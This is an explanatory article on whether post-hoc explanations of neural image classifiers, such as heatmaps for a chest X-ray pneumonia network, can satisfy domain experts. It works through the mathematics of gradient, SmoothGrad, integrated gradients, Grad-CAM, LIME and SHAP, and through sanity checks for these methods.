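# Whether post-hoc explanations of neural classifiers can satisfy domain experts

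## Opaque classifiers and explanations made afterwards

A neural classifier is a trained network that assigns an input, such as an X-ray, to one of several classes, but its output doesn't include reasons. Post-hoc explanations are an attempt to supply them. After training, a separate procedure produces an account of the model's output, often as colours over the image. Many recipients of these explanations are domain experts, such as physicians or factory inspectors, who know the classifier's subject but usually know little about machine learning. Research on these procedures is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. Computer scientists, philosophers and physicians disagree about whether the explanations give domain experts what they need.

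### A network that reads chest X-rays

Suppose a physician submits a patient's chest X-ray to a neural network, which returns only a 0.84 probability of pneumonia. The patient has a cough but no fever, and the X-ray looks nearly clear to the physician. She can prescribe antibiotics, order another test or disregard the number.

In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) built a 121-layer network of this kind. They used a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software had labelled the images by searching the radiologists' written reports for the names of diseases. The team trained the network on 98,637 of the images and kept the rest for checking.

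Training repeats a few steps many times. The computer shrinks an image to a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, and the network turns the pixel values into a single number through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple operations such as replacing negative values with zero. The multipliers are the network's weights. A last operation squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A loss function then scores the error:

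L = −w₊ · y · log p − w₋ · (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

Here p is the network's output, and y is 1 for films labeled pneumonia and 0 for the others. The factors w₊ and w₋ make the rarer class count for more. For a film labeled pneumonia, the loss is about 0.1 times w₊ if the output is 0.9 and about 2.3 times w₊ if it is 0.1. The backpropagation algorithm computes which direction to move each weight to lower the loss. The computer moves each weight a small step in that direction, then repeats the process with the next 16 images.

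Each label in this procedure is a yes or a no without a location, so the classifier can learn any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not it is in the lungs. These features include shortcuts, such as a marker on the film, which predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the condition.

Even the 0.84 has to be interpreted with care. If one training image in a hundred has the pneumonia label, w₊ is 0.99 and w₋ is 0.01, and a network that minimized this loss perfectly would return 0.84 for films of which only about five in a hundred have the label. The physician also knows things that the network does not receive, such as that the patient has no fever. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that it is hard to judge how much such information should change a risk score when nobody can follow the model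 behind it. If the physician disagrees with the number, she cannot rationally resolve the disagreement, because she cannot understand how the network reached its output. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, call this the "reconciliation problem", a term they take from Maya Krishnan's work.

### Opacity, secrecy and size

A complete list of a network's weights would not help a domain expert understand its classifications. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) says that anyone can inspect the values but nobody can survey them. In a formula written by a person, a weight multiplies something with a name, such as body temperature. In the sixtieth layer of a network, a weight multiplies a mixture of many earlier values, to which no one assigned a meaning. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*,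 quote Boge's earlier description of such parameters as "devoid of content". A weight's position in the list doesn't show what it means either, because the units of a simple ten-unit layer can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing any output, as long as their connections move with them.

Whether training is also opaque depends on what one wants to know about it. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* calls the procedure transparent, because each update follows a known rule. Hatherley and colleagues say training is often opaque, because tiny changes in the data, even in the order of the images, affect the final network, so nobody can predict it from the data. These positions are compatible, because knowing the rule doesn't make its result predictable. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes Boge's similar distinction between opacity about how a network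 learns and opacity about what it learns; the physician's trouble is mostly with the second.

*Data over dialogue* (2025) applies to medicine Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification of the reasons a model can be opaque to its users. The owner may conceal the system, or the user may lack the technical knowledge to interpret it. In the remaining cases, which the chapter calls "cognitive mismatch", no account that humans can understand captures how the system reaches its result. Publishing the system would end the concealment, and a course in machine learning would give the user the missing knowledge, but neither would explain to the physician, or to the engineers who built the network, why this film scored 0.84.

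In this last situation the model is a black box, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output even with full access to it. Rudin also applies the term to proprietary models, which groups together problems that have different remedies. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate a person's risk of reoffending, is secret, but according to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* its documentation indicates that it is not too complicated to understand.

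Opacity is also relative to a person. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, distinguishes systems that are opaque only to the people they affect, systems that are also opaque to analysts, and systems that would be opaque to any analyst even with the best design efforts. Müller cites Paul Humphreys's definition, which says that a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge of it. On this definition, an explanation can reduce opacity for a physician by changing what the physician knows, without changing the network.

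Size contributes to a classifier's opacity, since nobody can hold millions of weights in mind, but it is not the only factor. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observes that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A large model can also be easy to follow for a single case. A balanced decision tree with a million end points needs only about twenty yes-or-no questions for any one patient, and a physician can follow the path if each question concerns something like blood pressure. A neural network uses nearly all its weights on every film, and its intermediate values have no names. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), reject calling these networks black boxes at all, because people designed and built them and so know their mechanism. People do know the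 general mechanism, but that knowledge does not answer a physician's question about a particular film.

### Transparent models and post-hoc explanations

A transparent model is one whose own computation people can follow. For example, a hypothetical rule might give one point each for fever, cough, fast breathing and a crackling sound in the chest, and recommend treatment at three points. Lipton's strictest test of transparency is whether a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The rule passes this test, and a physician who disagrees with its advice can say which point she would not have given. Rudin argues that people should use only models like this, or others with an interpretable form, for high-stakes decisions.

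A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output, produced after training by a separate procedure that leaves the black box in place. One attraction is convenience, since a radiology department can often attach such a procedure to a network it already runs (van der Velden, 2023, in *Explainable AI*). Hatherley and colleagues describe these procedures as working backwards from a record of the black box's inputs and outputs. That is true of many, but some heatmap procedures, including the one that produces CheXNet's heatmaps, read the network's internal values.

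The methods differ in what they deliver to the expert:

- An attribution is a score for each part of the input, meant to show how much that part mattered to the output, and a heatmap, or saliency map, is an attribution drawn as colours over an image.
- A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates the black box, either everywhere or only for inputs close to the one in question.
- A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the input that would have changed the output, for instance the same chest X-ray redrawn so that the classifier no longer reports fluid around the lung.
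- A concept-based explanation relates the output to a property from the expert's own vocabulary, such as an irregular border.
- An explanation by similar cases retrieves earlier images that the network represents in nearly the same way, much as a doctor might support a treatment plan with case studies.

The categories overlap somewhat, since software can draw a surrogate model's weights as a heatmap, and text can convey most of the other kinds of explanation. Most of these methods can explain a single output, which is what a physician seeing a patient needs. Some can explain the model as a whole, which may matter more to a hospital deciding whether to buy it.

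### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model's output depends on. It is plausible if it matches what an expert would point to. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticize many researchers for conflating the two. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, because readers mistake it for the model's reasoning. Their paper concerns natural language processing (NLP), which deals with text, but the distinction applies equally to images.

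Suppose the network's score of 0.84 really depends on a marker in the corner of the film. A heatmap that colours a faint cloudy patch in the lower lung is then plausible but unfaithful, and it will reassure the physician. If the heatmap faithfully colours the marker instead, it will look absurd, and she may well dismiss it as a broken explanation, even though she could have learned from it not to trust the score.

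Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by eye, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. An expert's verdict on a heatmap therefore measures its plausibility. There is also usually no known correct explanation to compare it with, which Schuster and Boge call the ground-truth problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

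Rudin goes further and argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong, because one that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. This argument is strong against a surrogate model offered as a full replica, but weaker against more modest explanations. The statement "the output would fall if this marker were gone" can be true while leaving out nearly everything else about the network. Jacovi and Goldberg draw a more practical conclusion from a similar premise. They expect no explanation method to be faithful everywhere, so they call for degrees of faithfulness, which would let people judge whether a method is faithful enough for a certain model, task or group of inputs.

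### What it means to satisfy an expert

"Satisfy" has several meanings, and the difference matters for every test of these methods. A physician may like an explanation, correctly read from it what the procedure computes, use it to make better decisions or detect errors, or come to understand the model through it. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) treats a user's impression that her search for an explanation has succeeded as one requirement, separate from the requirements that the explanation be truthful enough and well communicated.

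Experts can like an explanation without understanding it or benefiting from it. Suppose a physician likes a heatmap over the lower lung but takes the red to mean diseased tissue, when it marks pixels that the procedure scored as important to the classifier's output. If she then treats a healthy patient because of the heatmap, that is over-reliance, which means following a model's advice when it is wrong. A colleague might read the same colours correctly but gain nothing, having already noticed the patch.

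An explanation can improve an expert's decisions without helping her understand the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. A similar system for X-rays would colour a random stretch of lung when the model is right and the empty margin of the film when it is wrong. A physician would soon trust the model more when the lung was coloured, and her decisions would improve. Yet every heatmap would misrepresent what the output depended on.

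Detecting errors can mean catching a wrong answer about one patient or catching a fault in the classifier. The heatmap over the marker might lead her to the fault even if this patient does have pneumonia and the answer is right by luck, but she would still not know what the network does with films that have no marker. Understanding the network may not help with the case at hand. She could learn that it responds to any cloudy area, whatever the cause, and still be unable to tell what caused the cloudy area in this patient's film.

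*Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023) summarizes two models of explainability, by Langer and colleagues and by Hoffman and colleagues, that put these effects in a fixed order: explanatory information produces understanding, which then serves the user's further goals. The random heatmaps are a counterexample to any claim that those goals can be reached only through understanding. Langer and colleagues also distinguish between whether a goal is met and whether the user can tell that it is met, a distinction that *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies to managers on building sites. Similarly, the X-ray network might be entirely reliable even if the physician has no grounds for thinking so. Lipton recommends naming the objective first and then showing that the explanation achieves it. Asking only whether doctors are "satisfied" does not specify an objective for the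 explanation to achieve.

### Two things the expert cannot inspect

Whatever the objective, the physician can no more inspect the procedure that produces the explanation than she can inspect the network. Rudin remarks that anyone looking for a fault now has two models to troubleshoot. The two are opaque in somewhat different ways. A heatmap procedure may be a short algorithm that an engineer can follow step by step, so the physician's difficulty with it is partly a lack of training. But following the steps is not enough for the engineer to know whether the colours show what the network's output depends on. Schuster and Boge warn that the colours may reflect correlations in the data or artefacts of the explanation method.

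The obvious comparison is with the physician's own reading of the film, but the reasoning behind that reading is also partly hidden. Lipton allows that people may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another, and Hatherley and colleagues make a similar point about experts. A radiologist who circles a patch on the film has given her own post-hoc explanation. If a heatmap matches her circle, the two explanations agree, but neither directly records how the judgement behind it was made.

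## Computing a gradient-based explanation

Gradient-based heatmaps use the same backpropagation algorithm that trains the network. To explain the output for one image, software keeps the weights fixed and computes how the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Gradient-based methods differ in what they measure. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) lists two of them, saliency maps and Grad-CAM, among the methods that researchers have brought into medical imaging. It also lists LIME and SHAP, which work differently.

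### The plain gradient and gradient times input

Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the film's pixel values, and let S(x) be the network's pneumonia score just before the last operation squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. An output of 0.84 corresponds to a score of about 1.66. The gradient is the list of slopes ∂S/∂xᵢ, one for each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned these slopes into heatmaps. They treated the score near a given image as a straight-line function:

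S(x + d) ≈ S(x) + d₁ · ∂S/∂x₁ + d₂ · ∂S/∂x₂ + …

Here dᵢ is a small change to pixel i. If the slope at a pixel is 0.3, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.003. Simonyan and colleagues coloured each pixel by the size of its slope, ignoring the sign, so the map shows which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network.

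The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, but a physician may well want to know what produced the 0.84. In a made-up example, the score is S = 2x₁ + 0.1x₂, and a film has x₁ = 0.01 and x₂ = 1. The slopes are 2 and 0.1, so the first pixel dominates the heatmap, even though it contributes only 0.02 to the score and the second contributes 0.1.

Multiplying each slope by the pixel's value gives the contributions in this example. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) writes the method, gradient times input, as

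aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

A neural network is not a linear function, so the product of the gradient and the input is only an estimate. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero.

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that when the gradient is multiplied by the input, a pixel with the value 0 can never appear on the map. If 0 stands for black, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognizes the ball correctly. Air is nearly black on a chest X-ray, so the map can also fail to highlight an air-filled region that matters for the diagnosis. Some networks take images whose values have been shifted to centre on zero, and for these the mid-grey pixels disappear instead. The multiplication can also copy a sharp edge from the X-ray into the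 map where the gradient has no edge.

Both methods fail when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small example with one input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. For example, x could be the density of a cloudy patch on an X-ray, and f the strength of the evidence for pneumonia. At x = 2 the slope is 0, and so is the slope times the input. Both methods therefore assign zero importance to x, even though it is the only input and raised f from 0 to 1. A patch could stay dark on the heatmap because it is already so dense that a little more density would make no difference.

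### Averaging over noisy copies

Slopes can also change abruptly between images that look the same. Smilkov and colleagues added imperceptible noise to a photograph and tracked the slopes for a single pixel as the noise increased. The network classified every version correctly, but the slopes changed a great deal. A heatmap of such slopes looks speckled.

Their remedy, SmoothGrad, makes n copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and averages the gradients:

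SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∂S(x + noiseₖ)/∂xᵢ

The result measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, on average, across noisy versions of the film. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They chose these settings by eye because they had no correct heatmap to compare with. They also acknowledged that the speckle might accurately reflect what the network does, in which case smoothing would remove real information.

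The attribution depends on the amount of noise. For f at x = 2, SmoothGrad's attribution is the share of noisy copies that fall below 1, where the slope is 1. With a standard deviation of 0.2, almost none do, so the attribution is practically 0. With a standard deviation of 1, it is about 0.16. Noise can also produce impossible images. For example, half the noisy copies of a completely black pixel are darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad's maps to such out-of-range values.

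### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with the levelling-off by comparing the image with a baseline, a reference input that is meant to contain no evidence. Their method, integrated gradients, answers how the pixels share the difference between the output for the film and the output for the baseline. If F is the network's output and b is the baseline, the attribution for pixel i is

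IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Software approximates the integral by blending the baseline into the film in small steps and computing the gradient at each step. It then averages each pixel's gradients and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. If the baseline is black, the blends are darker copies of the film. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps to come within 5% of the integral.

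The attributions add up to F(x) − F(b), a property called completeness. If the network returns 0.84 for the film and 0.04 for a black image, the pixels' attributions should add up to 0.80. Engineers can use this to check the arithmetic, since a sum that is off means they need more steps.

For f at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the blends run from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average slope is one half. Multiplying this by the change in x, which is 2, gives an attribution of 1. With a baseline of 1, the blends run from 1 to 2, the slope is 0 throughout, and the attribution is 0. Both results are correct, since f(2) − f(0) is 1 and f(2) − f(1) is 0. They differ because each compares the same prediction with a different baseline.

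Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline for which the output is near zero. This would rule out the baseline of 1, but it doesn't always leave a single candidate. For example, the two-pixel score max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both pixels are 1, and 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 0). With (0, 0) as the baseline, each pixel gets half the credit, but with (1, 0), the second pixel gets all of it.

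### Choosing a baseline for a chest X-ray

Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline both for photographs and for retinal images that a network grades for eye disease. Black is a reasonable stand-in for the absence of any object in a photograph, but brightness has a clinical meaning in a medical image, and black may be a sign of disease.

In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) work out the consequences of the choice of baseline. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and the sign on the X-ray can be a missing lung boundary. Where the X-ray and the baseline are both black, xᵢ − bᵢ is 0, so the pixel gets no attribution however the network uses it. Blurred or random-noise baselines are unlike anything in the training data, and nobody knows how far to trust gradients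 computed on them.

Geiger and colleagues therefore propose that a baseline should give a near-neutral output, look like a plausible medical image, and stay close to the patient's own image. They used two kinds of generative model to create a healthy version of each image, which served as the baseline.

They then measured how much of the total attribution fell outside the region that annotators had marked as diseased. On chest X-rays, the share was 92% with a black baseline, 90% with an all-white one, 87% with a blurred one, and 85% with healthy versions from the better of the two generators. The improvement was larger for pressure recordings of the oesophagus, where the share fell from 85% to 72%. The X-ray gains are modest, and they are gains in plausibility, because the measure compares attributions with annotators' judgments.

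A healthy baseline can make a shortcut harder to find. Suppose the pneumonia network responds partly to a white marker in the corner of the film. A generator that removes the disease will probably leave the marker unchanged. Integrated gradients always gives an attribution of 0 to pixels that are the same in both images, so the heatmap would omit the marker however strongly the network responds to it. A black baseline could have exposed it. The network's output for the healthy version would remain suspiciously high, which might serve as a warning, but the heatmap doesn't show that output.

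### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, scores regions instead of single pixels. It uses the feature maps inside the network. Each of these is a small grid of numbers recording how strongly some pattern occurs at each place in the image. For a late layer, software computes the gradient of the score with respect to every number in every map, and averages the gradients within each map to get one weight per map:

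wₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Aᵏ is the k-th feature map and Z is the number of cells in it. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values replaced by zero:

L = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

It answers the question of where on the film the network finds patterns that, on balance, raise the score.

Suppose a layer has two 2-by-2 feature maps. The first might detect hazy texture and have an average gradient of 0.5, while the second might detect crisp, normal blood vessels and have an average gradient of −0.5.

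| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second map | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 2 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Heatmap | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The heatmap has one warm cell and three cells that are blank for different reasons. The top right holds the strongest evidence in the film, but it is evidence against pneumonia. The bottom left has evidence for and against pneumonia that cancels out, and the bottom right has no evidence.

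Some networks, including CheXNet, end by averaging each feature map and adding up the averages with fixed weights. In these networks, the weighted sums add up to the score, apart from a constant. Here they add up to −1. If the constant is zero, the network's output is 0.27, a low probability of pneumonia, but the heatmap shows only a patch in favour of pneumonia.

Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because they wanted the map to locate one kind of object. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the negative region on the map for "cat" is likely to be the dog. Keeping the negative values raised the error rate on an object-location test from 59.65% to 74.98%. A pneumonia classifier has no second object to exclude, and its negative regions may be the healthy-looking lung that a physician would want to weigh against the patch. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a variant that reverses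 the sign of the gradients, which in the example would highlight only the top right cell. A physician would need both maps to see the evidence for and against pneumonia.

### Settings behind the colours

The physician sees a coloured overlay but not the settings that produced it. An engineer chose those settings, or they are the software package's defaults.

| Setting | Common choice | What it changes |
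|---|---|---|
| Baseline, in integrated gradients | Black image | Which pixels can receive credit, and how much credit there is to share |
| Layer, in Grad-CAM | Last convolutional layer | Where the warm regions lie; maps from earlier layers locate objects less well |
| Smoothing, in SmoothGrad | Noise of 10–20%, about 50 copies | How speckled the map looks, and how far from the actual film the average extends |
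| Enlargement, in Grad-CAM | Interpolation from a coarse grid | How smooth and precise the outlines appear |
| Colour scale | Extreme values capped, sign often dropped | Which differences are visible, and whether evidence against the diagnosis appears |

Enlarging the map can make it look more precise than the calculation behind it. In some of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last feature maps have 14 by 14 cells. On a film of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, and the smooth contours in the final picture come from interpolation between the blocks. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that this coarseness is why their maps missed the thin frames of bicycles. A map could miss a fine line on an X-ray, such as the edge of a collapsed lung, for the same reason.

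Choosing how to colour the map takes judgement. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest, and that without a cap the map may be almost entirely black. They recommend capping values at the 99th percentile. On a 224 by 224 film, this gives the top 500 or so pixels the same colour, even if one has a gradient a hundred times larger than another's. Software also commonly rescales each map to its own maximum, so the brightest red may represent a large gradient on one patient's film and a tiny one on the next.

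Dropping the sign can change what a map appears to show. In the retina example, Sundararajan and colleagues coloured positive attributions green and negative ones red. The edges of the lesions came out positive and the interiors negative, so they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. If they had coloured pixels only by the size of the attribution, the map would have highlighted the whole lesion, and a specialist would probably have concluded that the network had detected the lesion as a whole.

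### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP need no gradients because they run the classifier many times on altered inputs and use only the outputs. Ozer, Guler and colleagues (2026) note in *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* that this makes them flexible but slow. A hospital can apply them to a commercial network whose weights the vendor keeps secret.

LIME builds a surrogate model for one film. Software divides the film into patches, hides a random selection of them, records the classifier's output, and repeats this many times. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

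g(z) = c₀ + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + …

Here zⱼ is 1 if patch j is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The fitting procedure gives more weight to versions close to the original film. The numbers c₁, c₂ and so on are the explanation.

SHAP adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. To score patch j, it compares the output with and without that patch for every possible selection J of the other patches. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the formula for d features:

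Φⱼ = Σ_J [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] · (v(J with j) − v(J))

In this formula, |J| is the number of patches in J, and v(J) is the average output when only the patches in J keep their actual values. The fraction makes the result an average over all the orders in which one could reveal the patches. Twelve patches give 4,096 selections, so software usually uses a sample of them.

SHAP and integrated gradients can disagree even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of 0 for both inputs. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input along the whole path from the baseline and so determines the output. SHAP assigns half to each input, because the output rises only when both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat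 subjective.

These methods also have the baseline problem, since software that hides a patch has to put something in its place. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, describes the reference value in a related method, DeepLIFT, as a typical uninformative background value that the user chooses. Choosing such a value for a lung is no easier than picking a baseline for integrated gradients.

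### Exact calculation and imitation

The software computes a gradient by applying the rules of calculus to the classifier's own weights, so the slopes are exact apart from rounding. A surrogate has different weights and only approximates the classifier, so LIME's formula might give 0.70 for a film that the classifier scores at 0.84. The physician would then be reading an explanation of a model that gives her patient a different score.

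Some methods fall between these two cases. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients compute exact gradients on altered copies of the film, and using more copies or steps reduces the numerical error. Grad-CAM starts from exact gradients but averages them and discards part of the result. SHAP's formula uses the classifier's own outputs, but KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate SHAP values, fits a linear model much as LIME does.

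Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight methods, including the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP, all fit a linear model to the classifier. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use to compare the linear model with the classifier and in how they measure the mismatch. The plain gradient is the limiting case in which the alterations shrink to nothing. Grad-CAM doesn't fit this scheme. Han and colleagues also prove that a linear explanation that is accurate for one set of inputs will be inaccurate for some other set, unless the classifier is itself linear. A gradient therefore gives the exact slope at one point but only approximates what the classifier does with noticeably different films.

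That approximation can be arbitrarily bad. For example, the function h(x) = x has slope 1 everywhere. Adding the ripple 0.001 · sin(5000x) changes the output by at most 0.001 but raises the slope at x = 0 to 6. Subtracting the ripple instead lowers that slope to −4. All three slopes are exact, even though the functions behave almost identically.

Günther and colleagues prove a formal version of this observation. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone would have allowed. If all one knows about a model is that it is differentiable, its exact gradient at one point is not informative, because a model with that gradient could still make any predictions on a finite sample of other inputs. The gradient becomes informative if one also knows a limit on how fast it can change between inputs. They prove this for tabular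 data and leave images to future work, but the abrupt changes that Smilkov and colleagues measured are a reason to doubt that ordinary image networks have a useful limit of this kind. Surrogates don't avoid the difficulty. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP when the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth.

Even if the gradient changed slowly, the physician would still have much to work out. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address the interactions between inputs or the logic the network applies to them. Red over the lower lung could mean that the network responds to the density of the patch, its blurred outline, or the way it hides the edge of the heart.

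## Checking that the explanation reflects the classifier

An engineer can test a heatmap method before any physician sees its output. Nobody has a correct heatmap to compare with, so the engineer changes something and checks whether the map or the classifier responds as it should. The engineer can damage the network or the film, or run a second method on the same film.

### Destroying the weights

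An edge detector is a simple filter that traces sharp transitions in a picture without using any classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that its output looks strikingly like some published heatmaps. On a chest X-ray it would trace the ribs, the heart and the outline of any dense patch, and a physician could easily take the result for an explanation. They proposed a randomization test to expose methods that behave like this:

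1. Compute the heatmap for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again.
3. Work down through the network until no trained weights remain.
4. Compare each new map with the original, both by eye and with similarity measures. One of these is rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

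If a map shows what the trained network depends on, it should change when the network's weights are replaced with random ones, because a network with random weights has learned nothing about pneumonia. In a second version of the test, the engineer shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it fits more than 95% of them. This network has only memorized the labels of its training images and does no better than chance on new ones, so its maps should also differ from the original network's.

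Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on a large photograph classifier and on small networks that recognize handwritten digits or clothing.

| Method | What happened to the map |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | Changed (pass) |
| SmoothGrad | Changed substantially when the labels were random |
| Guided Backprop, Guided Grad-CAM | Stayed almost the same when the weights were random (fail) |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Looked much the same, but the signs were scrambled |

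Guided Backprop computes a gradient but discards negative values at each layer on the way back, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backprop result by a Grad-CAM map.

The last row of the table shows that judging maps by eye can mislead. In the integrated gradients map for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognizable after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomized. Yet the rank correlation of the signed values with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods in that row multiply a gradient by pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map even if the gradient is meaningless. Software that drops the sign before colouring the map would hide the only visible change.

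### Objections to the randomization test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can determine the result of a sanity check. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so the output of an untrained network may also depend mostly on the digit. Similar maps for the trained and untrained networks could then both be correct.

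Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained and an untrained network should depend on different things. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso when applied to the trained network, and both objects when applied to an untrained one. Guided Backprop had failed the same test on ordinary photographs. The evidence, mainly a set of example maps, shows that Guided Backprop's maps can depend on what the network has learned, but not that the method is faithful in general. They conclude that the test may be too weak to tell the existing methods apart.

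Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the network's weights are randomized. Random noise scores very well on this test because two noise maps have nothing in common. The gradients of many networks resemble noise, so the plain gradient may score well partly because its maps are noisy.

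They also show that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to some part of the film, no layer above them can either, so a faithful map should leave that part dark both before and after randomization. Strongly active units also tend to remain influential. By one of their theorems, if one group of units is five times as active as another group of the same size, the less active group makes the larger positive contribution at most about 6% of the time under random weights. Some networks also have connections that carry values around a layer unchanged. In one such network, the scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores after a layer's weights were randomized, so the map should not have changed much.

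Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check. Researchers still use it, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of image classifier. If the pneumonia network's map stays the same after all the trained weights are replaced, that is a strong reason to reject the method, at least until someone can explain why an untrained network should give the same map. A change in the map shows only that the method meets a minimal requirement.

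### Deleting what the map highlights

The deletion test damages the film instead of the network. Software replaces the highest-scoring pixels with a fill-in, such as black, and records the classifier's output. It continues down the ranking until nothing of the film is left. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) gives the score as the area under the resulting curve:

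Deletion = ∫₀¹ p(x_θ) dθ

Here x_θ is the film after software has replaced a share θ of its pixels, and p is the output. A low score is good, because it means that the output fell early. In this made-up example, two heatmaps explain the same film:

| Share of pixels replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, following map A | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
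| Output, following map B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

Map A does better. It may be the one that colours a marker in the corner, since the test measures how faithful a map is, regardless of whether it is plausible. The insertion test works in reverse. As *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes it, the software starts with only fill-in and adds the most important pixels first, so a large area under the curve is good.

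The main objection to blacking out parts of an X-ray is that the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Sara Hooker and colleagues argued that nobody can then tell whether the output fell because the evidence was gone or because the image was strange. Their test, Remove and Retrain, deletes the highlighted features and trains the network again without them. Elangovan and Ting (2026) write in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that this test showed many popular methods were no better than random at finding important features. However, retraining produces a different network, so the result is only indirect evidence about the network the hospital uses. A hospital that cannot retrain its vendor's model also cannot run the test. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* offers a correction that needs less computation,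 multiplying each output by a score for how normal the altered image looks.

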